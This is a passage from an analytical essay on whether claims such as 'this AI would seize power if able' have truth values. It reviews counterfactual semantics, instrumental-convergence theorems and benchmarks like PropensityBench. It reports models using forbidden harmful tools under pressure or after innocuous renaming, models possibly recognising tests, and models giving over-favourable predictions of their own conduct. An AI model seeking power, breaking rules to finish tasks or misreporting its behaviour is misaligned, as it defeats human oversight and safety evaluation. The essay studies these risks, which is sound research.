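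Determinism wouldn't do much to give these claims definite truth values, because most antecedents are too incomplete. "If the developer trained it further until it was able" doesn't specify the data, the order in which the model sees it, or when training stops. A full specification might leave only one possible result, but then the claim would be about that exact course of training, which nobody can describe.

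Hájek proposes to replace closeness with chance. On this account,

$$A > C \text{ is true just when } ch_t(C \mid A) = 1,$$

where $ch_t(C \mid A)$ is the chance of $C$ given $A$ at a time $t$ shortly, but not too shortly, before the antecedent would have come true. The power claim is false of our agent because the chance is 0.7. Unfortunately, "If I let go of this cup, it would fall" is also false, since a gust of wind might hold it up. Hájek accepts this and adds that many such claims are approximately true, as it is approximately true that France is hexagonal, and that we can reasonably go on making them. Hannes Leitgeb avoids the result by accepting a lower threshold. In Leitgeb's *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals* (2012), a very high chance is enough, and context determines what counts as very high.

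A developer could then say that one of the 7,000 systems "would leave the servers alone". Leitgeb could count this as true and Hájek as approximately true. But Hájek also notes that an approximation is unacceptable when the sentence draws attention to the unlikely possibility. For example, "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds wrong, even if we would almost certainly have chosen Rome. A safety assessment is about the unlikely outcome, so "would" is a poor way to report a 99.9% chance.

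### Giving the claim a probability

On Lewis's and Hájek's accounts, somebody who knows all the facts about the ten courses knows that the power claim is false, so she should give it a probability of zero, not 70%.

Sarah Moss's *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility* starts from this clash. Moss imagines holding a delicate china plate. There is a tiny chance that hot air would cushion its fall, but we are still nearly certain that it would break if she dropped it. She argues that several leading theories don't fit such ordinary judgments. She thinks a theory of meaning should specify what it would take for a sentence to be true without settling whether it is true.

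We can respect these judgments by holding that exactly one of the ten courses is the one that would have happened. The power claim then has a definite truth value, and the 70% reflects our uncertainty about it. In *Contra counterfactism*, Hájek attributes versions of this view to Moss and several others, and traces it back to the Molinists. The view faces the same grounding objection as Molinism, since nothing about the agent, the developer or the training seems to pick out one course.

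Hájek puts the probability inside the conditional instead, as Adams did with Saul's siege:

$$A >_p C \text{ is true just when } ch_t(C \mid A) = p.$$

"If the agent were able, it is 70% probable that it would seize power" is then true. Hájek thinks that "There is a 70% chance that it would seize power if it were able" can mean the same thing, which would explain why it sounds right. Both sides accept the 70% figure but disagree about whether it is the probability of a hidden fact about what would have happened.

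Hájek's version seems better for AI models because it doesn't require a fact that no test could reveal, and it treats a 70% chance as something we could in principle learn about by running the training many times.

### Choosing which courses count

So far all ten courses have counted equally. If a speaker says "with its present values", only courses 8 to 10 are relevant, and the agent doesn't seize power after any of them. If a speaker means "if the developer carried on as it is", only courses 1 to 5 are relevant, and the agent seizes power after all of them.

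| | All ten courses | Only those that preserve present values | Only those that continue the present recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | False | True |
| Stalnaker (1981) | Neither true nor false | False | True |
| Hájek | False | False | True |
| Probability | 70% | 0% | 100% |

Hájek doesn't use closeness, so for him the restriction has to be part of the antecedent. The theories disagree only in the first column. Once the speaker has said which courses she means, and the agent does the same thing after all of them, the theories all give the same truth value. "It would not seize power" is also true in the middle column, although on Lewis's account it is false in the first.

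If the conversation doesn't settle which courses count, we can apply supervaluation to standards of closeness, as Lewis in effect did, and call the claim definitely true or definitely false only if it has that truth value under every acceptable standard. If both restrictions are acceptable here, the power claim is indefinite, even though it has a definite truth value under each one.

The claim would be definitely true if courses 8 to 10 also ended with the agent in control. But it doesn't have to hold after all ten courses to be definitely true. If everyone in the conversation is discussing what this developer could plausibly do next, and courses 8 to 10 need a method nobody has invented, then every acceptable standard selects from courses 1 to 7, and the claim is definitely true in that conversation.

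Some standards of similarity between worlds give absurd results. Hájek imagines a coin wired to a doomsday machine that destroys the world if the coin lands tails. A world where it lands heads is much more like ours, but it doesn't follow that the coin would land heads. Similarly, if resemblance to our later history counted even slightly, and the closest worlds were otherwise tied, practically every model would count as harmless simply because a takeover changes so much. Lewis gave this kind of approximate match "little or no" weight, and Hájek points out that it should get none.

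Which courses count can also depend on what "this model" refers to. If it refers to a lineage, or to an agent that began when its training began, all ten courses are about it. If it refers to the assistant character, and that character can't survive a change of values, the character exists only after courses 8 to 10 and never seizes power. If it refers to the list of weights, no course makes the model more capable, and vacuists will count both the power claim and its opposite as true. We can also require a claim to be true on every acceptable reference, but few claims will pass unless the agent's conduct depends very little on which system we consider.

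### Would agents with almost any aims seek power?

The instrumental convergence thesis implies that an AI's conduct might depend very little on its final goals. According to the thesis, certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so in Nick Bostrom's formulation, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to make paperclips could both use money, computers and the ability to avoid being switched off. If both would seize power when able, the claim that a model would do so could be definitely true even if we don't know the model's aims, or if training would change them.

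*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) tests the thesis with a mathematical model. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each position in the tree gives it access to a set of lotteries, which assign probabilities to the outcomes. Tarsney treats power as the size of this set. The agent maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its utilities. They come from a random process that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no region of possible preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

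Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the sets of lotteries available from two positions. If $L_1$ contains everything in $L_2$ and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first position, but not certain to. If $L_1$ extends beyond $L_2$ in every direction, the agent chooses the first position with probability 1, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Having more money might come close to extending the set in every direction, since money helps with most things.

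Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore compares the shapes of the sets while ignoring which outcome is which, and still finds that agents are sometimes more likely to choose more power. But he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of every such agent.

His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with three possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome and has an even chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 3/5 instead of 1/2. We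 can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing how easy it is to please.

The thesis is more informative about agents that have a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Easily pleased and fussy agents both do at least as well with absolute power as in any other position, because each can choose its favourite outcome, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. The thesis is much less informative in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good options.

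So the power claim has its best chance of being definitely true when "able" means able to take almost everything. The case is much weaker when the prize is control of one company's servers, because whether the servers are worth the trouble then depends partly on the agent's aims. Even for absolute power, Tarsney's result is about how good it is to have power, and agents may also care how they get it. The employee with strong scruples stays honest even when success is certain. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent could be averse to seeking power, which would mean that no goal is one that practically every agent pursues. He also doesn't claim that the aims of real AI systems are anything like random.

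### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that power is useful for most goals and that most agents would pursue it. The first may be true without the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

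Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They studied agents that collect rewards as they move between states, and considered what happens if we shuffle an agent's reward values among the states. Roughly, they proved that at least as many shuffles favour a state that keeps more options open as favour one that keeps fewer. Being shut down leaves an agent with no options, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

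Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, although most ways of shuffling its values among the outcomes would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled ones. The theorem would be worrying if the agent could easily have had the shuffled values, but that depends on what its values are in nearby possible situations, which counting shuffles doesn't establish. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him any more likely to choose a crime.

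This objection seems right about the theorem. It is less convincing as reassurance about AI models, because their values may be much easier to disturb than Thorstad's. In the insecure-code experiments, a short course of narrow training changed a model's behavior in unrelated conversations. But that evidence is about particular training methods, and counting shuffled values doesn't add to it.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. If we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep, then by the same theorem most agents would tend to go there and stay. We could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one, the original argument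 about shutdown loses its force too. Tarsney's comparisons that ignore which outcome is which seem open to a similar worry, since they depend on how finely we divide the outcomes.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) objects that such theorems leave out almost everything about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices that designers will actually make. The theorems also tend to describe an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so. Thorstad points out that existing models already reproduce many human moral judgments. That is weak evidence about conduct, because an agent can understand a reason without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that somebody could argue this about advanced systems, but his point is that the theorems don't provide that argument.

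Convergence therefore doesn't make the power claim definitely true of today's models. It gives us some reason to expect that more than a few of the possible courses of training would lead to a system that seeks power, especially if the system could get nearly all of it, but it doesn't establish whether the proportion is three in ten or seven in ten.

### Deciding without a definite answer

None of the theories we have applied to all ten courses makes the power claim true, but a developer who knew the facts in our example shouldn't treat that as a reason to go ahead. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

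We can work out how small a chance would matter. Suppose that further training is worth 10 units if the resulting system behaves well and costs 1,000 if it seizes power. With $p$ as the chance of a seizure, the training is worth doing only if

$$10(1 - p) > 1000p,$$

which requires $p$ to be below about 1%. A model with a 2% chance of seizing power isn't one that "would seize power if it were able" on any of these theories, and the training would still be a bad bet.

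The decision also tells us which probability to use. A developer choosing between the ten courses has no use for the average of 70%. If she can identify courses 8 to 10 in advance, she should pick one of them, and the risk is then zero. A regulator can't choose the course and has to predict what the developer will do. If there is a 90% chance that the developer will continue its present recipe, and the courses within each group are equally likely, the chance of a seizure is

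$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.94.$$

A manager might only want to know whether the agent she is using now has a hidden wish to control the servers. The courses that change its values are irrelevant to her question, and the answer is that the agent wouldn't take control even if it could. The regulator can be alarmed and the manager reassured about the same agent without contradicting each other, as long as neither says without qualification that it would, or would not, seize power if it were able.

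## What can tests on present models show?

In the example of the ten courses of training, the manager and the regulator knew what the agent would do after each one. Real developers have only the present model, the tests they can run on it, and its answers when they ask what it would do.

### Handing a model dangerous tools

Sehwag and colleagues released PropensityBench in November 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Each scenario gives a model a job in cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security, or "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself and dominating other agents. The model gets two tools that would each finish the job, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do.

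Every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the model learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, which it can't fix. It can keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool. Meanwhile it receives up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it to finish, the last of them from executives or board members. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: a deadline, financial losses, shrinking computing resources, threats to replace the model, offers of influence, or hints that hardly anyone is checking what it does. Combining the 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

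A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the harmful tool at least once, averaged over the four areas. The table gives scores for six of the 12 models.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and harmless tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
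| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash looked almost as safe as o3 until it began receiving messages that put it under pressure, which is a good reason to test models this way. The 77.8% figure is the share of runs in which the model used the harmful tool at least once. A run can last 156 turns, so the figure isn't the chance of misconduct on any one occasion.

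For the last column, the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names. For example, they renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it with the same warning, but o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Much of its good behaviour seems to have depended on how the tool's name sounded. The models hadn't misunderstood the rule, because when asked directly, they answered in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool.

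### From tools to abilities

PropensityBench tests a very pure form of the equipment reading. The harmful tool takes no inputs, so using it requires almost no skill, and the test doesn't change the model's weights or otherwise make the model itself more capable. The hints that nobody is checking belong to the opportunity reading.

To get from these scores to what a more capable version would do, we would have to assume that:

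1. The model behaved as it would have outside a test.
2. A model that leaves a harmful tool alone when somebody offers it would also reject harmful plans that it thought of by itself.
3. Breaking a rule to finish a job comes from the same tendency as seizing power.
4. The training that supplies the new abilities leaves that tendency as it is.
5. The new abilities don't change the choices that the model faces.

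All five are doubtful. Newer results on whether models behave normally in tests are hard to interpret. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) ran part of PropensityBench on more recent models, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 with a little reasoning used the harmful tool in any of the ten conditions in the final test. These models may be better behaved, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a public test.

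The link to seizing power is also weak. Sehwag and colleagues had another AI model classify the reasons that models gave for using the harmful tool, and the most common reason was that the task required it. A model that uses the tool for that reason may have no interest in power, though it could still do a great deal of damage if somebody gave it a job that power would help with. Training may also change the tendency, since the insecure-code experiments showed how easily training can shift a model's conduct.

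The last assumption could fail in either direction. A more capable agent might find a safe way around a broken tool, an option the test rules out. It might also notice harmful shortcuts that nobody had thought to forbid. So we can't treat the scores as either an upper or a lower limit on how a more capable version would behave.

Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents exceeded the authority people had given them, provide similar evidence. They show that some agents will do this when their environment allows it, but not what those agents would do with abilities they lack.

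### Is the tendency separate from the ability?

Sehwag and colleagues report a result that seems to help with the assumption about training. They compared each model's safety (100 minus its score) with its rating on LMArena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity, so making models smarter doesn't by itself make them safer.

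A high rating does not guarantee safety, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the best ratings and the worst score. But the correlation between rating and score comes from only 12 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so there could be a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

The bigger problem is that the correlation compares different models, whereas the power claim is about changing one model. Even if strength and temper are unrelated among adults, steroids could change a person's temper while making them stronger.

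Comparisons between related models are closer to what we need, but their results are mixed. OpenAI's o4-mini came after o3-mini, and whether it looks safer depends on the tool names. It scored 17 points lower than o3-mini when the names sounded harmful and about 8 points higher when they didn't. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers two families of models working under pressure to meet performance targets. The larger model behaved worse than the smaller one in one family and better in the other. The paper's proposed explanation is that ability strengthens whichever consideration already dominates a model's planning, whether hitting the target or respecting the rules. If so, greater ability makes a model's existing priorities matter more, much as better odds did for the employee who could hack her company's payment system.

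The effect of capability can also depend on the training environment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with 11 models in three environments. Larger models tended to be less prone to harmful exploitation in therapy-style conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84), but more prone to it in the environments involving advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). Capability may also change the form of misconduct without changing the amount. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports that more capable models still misbehaved, but in different ways.

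A tendency could still stay fixed while ability grows. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation of criminal activity, included two Claude models that carried out their steps about equally well but differed widely in how much needless harm they tended to do. So models with similar abilities can have different tendencies. A developer has to check each time whether a particular course of training raises ability without changing a model's tendencies.

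### Finding a population to compare with

An evaluator can often find out what an agent would do in different surroundings by changing the surroundings. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) gives a simple example. Two agents had to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side had the reward. Both agents found it almost every time. When the researchers moved the reward without changing the floor, one agent still found it, but the other went to the correct side only about half the time because it had been relying on the floor. Renaming the tools in PropensityBench is the same kind of experiment.

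Sometimes nobody can rerun the agent. Déletang and colleagues imagine two rooms that each contain a red pill and a green one, with a gate to only one room open. We see an unfamiliar agent take the red pill and ask what it would have taken if the other gate had been open. To answer, they trained one agent to like red pills and another to like green ones, and assumed that the unfamiliar agent was equally likely to be of either type. Having seen it take the red pill, they put the chance that it was a red-lover at 99.6%. The chance that it would have taken red in the other room was then

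$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 \approx 0.992.$$

This answer depends on which types of agent we consider possible. Suppose a third type, just as common, always takes the pill nearest the gate, which is red in one room and green in the other. Then what we saw fits the third type as well as it fits a red-lover, and the chance that the agent would have taken red in the other room drops to about 50%. Déletang and colleagues conclude that we can't make meaningful counterfactual claims about a particular agent without a suitable reference class, meaning a population of similar agents that we already know something about. They also point out that nobody can check such claims by experiment.

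An evaluator can often avoid this problem on the opportunity and equipment readings by rerunning the model, but that doesn't work on the capability reading, so there she needs a population of models.

Tests on other present-day models can be quite informative. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average conduct of other models was a fairly good guide to which situations would lead a given model to misbehave. But it was much better for some behaviours than others, with a correlation of 0.89 for cheating to gain points in an exam and −0.09 for breaking an airline's booking rules. These tests also show only how systems with today's abilities behave, while the power claim is about a system with greater abilities.

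A better population would consist of pairs, each containing a model before a round of training and the model that came out of it. Suppose a developer had tested 20 such pairs, and in 16 of them the later model still behaved as the earlier one had in comparable situations. The developer could then reasonably guess that the next round has about an 80% chance of preserving the present model's conduct. Sehwag and colleagues suggest tracking propensity across successive versions as future work. To do this well, a developer would need to measure each propensity the same way every time. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes one approach, which places each propensity on a scale from −3 to 3.

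Even this population has a serious gap, because it is unlikely to include any system that could take lasting control away from people. The employee with mild scruples stole only once her odds were good enough. If we had studied only employees with poor odds, we would have learned little from their honesty about what they would do with good odds. Similarly, a tendency to behave well could survive 20 rounds of training and fail in the first round where seizing power was worthwhile.

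### Asking the model

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than measuring what it does. Blandfort and Pawar tested how accurate such answers are, using nine public evaluations that covered, among other things, lying under pressure, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and the PropensityBench scenarios. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries. They first measured how often each model showed a behavior under various conditions. Then they asked questions of the form "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you do it?" and calculated the correlation between the answers and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the rates, and 0 would mean no relationship.

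| Source of the prediction | Correlation with what the model did |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact test items | 0.35 |
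| What other models actually did | 0.53 |

The models could apparently predict roughly how AI assistants behave, but they had little information specific to themselves. Their predictions about their own behavior also tended to be too favorable. Where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On PropensityBench they almost always predicted that they would not use the harmful tool, and their predicted rates were on average 42 points too low. The three most advanced models were no better at predicting their own behavior.

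The correlations show only whether a model can tell in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. The researchers left out cases where a model never misbehaved, because there was nothing to correlate. A well-behaved model that says "I would never do that" may be right, but a badly behaved model may say it too. In *VirtualCrime*, the two Claude models with very different tendencies both refused at high rates when the researchers questioned them afterwards.

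Models seem able to report large changes in their own character. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them so, and as less harmful after further training had corrected them. In some smaller models, though, the self-ratings fell after the correction while measured harmfulness stayed higher. This is worrying because someone relying on the self-ratings could wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

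Perhaps a developer could train a model to predict its own behaviour better. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the predictions they were trained to make, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

The power claim goes well beyond what the models in this study had to predict, which was their own conduct in situations researchers could put them in. When a model predicts what it would do if it were far more capable, its answer is about a system that doesn't exist, and the self-conception experiments showed that a little training can change whether the model counts that system as "I". The answer may be a sensible guess about AI in general, but we shouldn't treat it as a confession or a promise.

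### Does it matter whether it is the same agent?

Someone responsible for safety might say that the question of identity is a distraction. If a company's next system takes over its servers, the damage is the same whether that system is today's model, a counterpart of it or something new. On this view, the company should test the next system once it exists instead of asking what "this model" would have done.

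This seems right about what we ultimately care about. But the company has to decide whether to train the next system before it can test it, and testing the finished system may be too late if it can recognise tests or do harm during testing. Until the next system can be tested, the evidence comes from present models, and it applies to the next system only if whatever produced their conduct carries over.

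Tests on a present model can be evidence about a more capable one even if the two are different agents. Suppose a company trains two models from scratch on the same data, with the same rewards. On most of the views we have considered, they are different agents. Yet if the rewards taught one of them to cheat, there is good reason to suspect the other. Drug regulators reason similarly when they rely on a trial of one batch of pills to approve the next, because the factory made both by the same process. Conversely, if an agent lasts for as long as its training continues, the same agent could lose every aim that the company had tested for.

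Test results can therefore apply to a more capable model even if it isn't the same model, and they may fail to apply even if it is. That depends on whether the cause of the behaviour persists, and a test score often doesn't identify the cause. Suppose o4-mini avoided harmful tools mainly because their names sounded alarming, and its successor inherited this habit. The successor would get the same reassuring score of 15.8%, but it would use most of the tools it had avoided if somebody renamed them. A developer who knew only that the score was unchanged couldn't tell that this would happen.

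If a company is deciding whether to give its present model an administrator's password or to monitor it less closely, it will be running the same weights that it tested. It still has to consider whether the tests were realistic, but not what further training might have changed. A company that plans to make the model more capable has to consider both, even if it calls the result "the same model".
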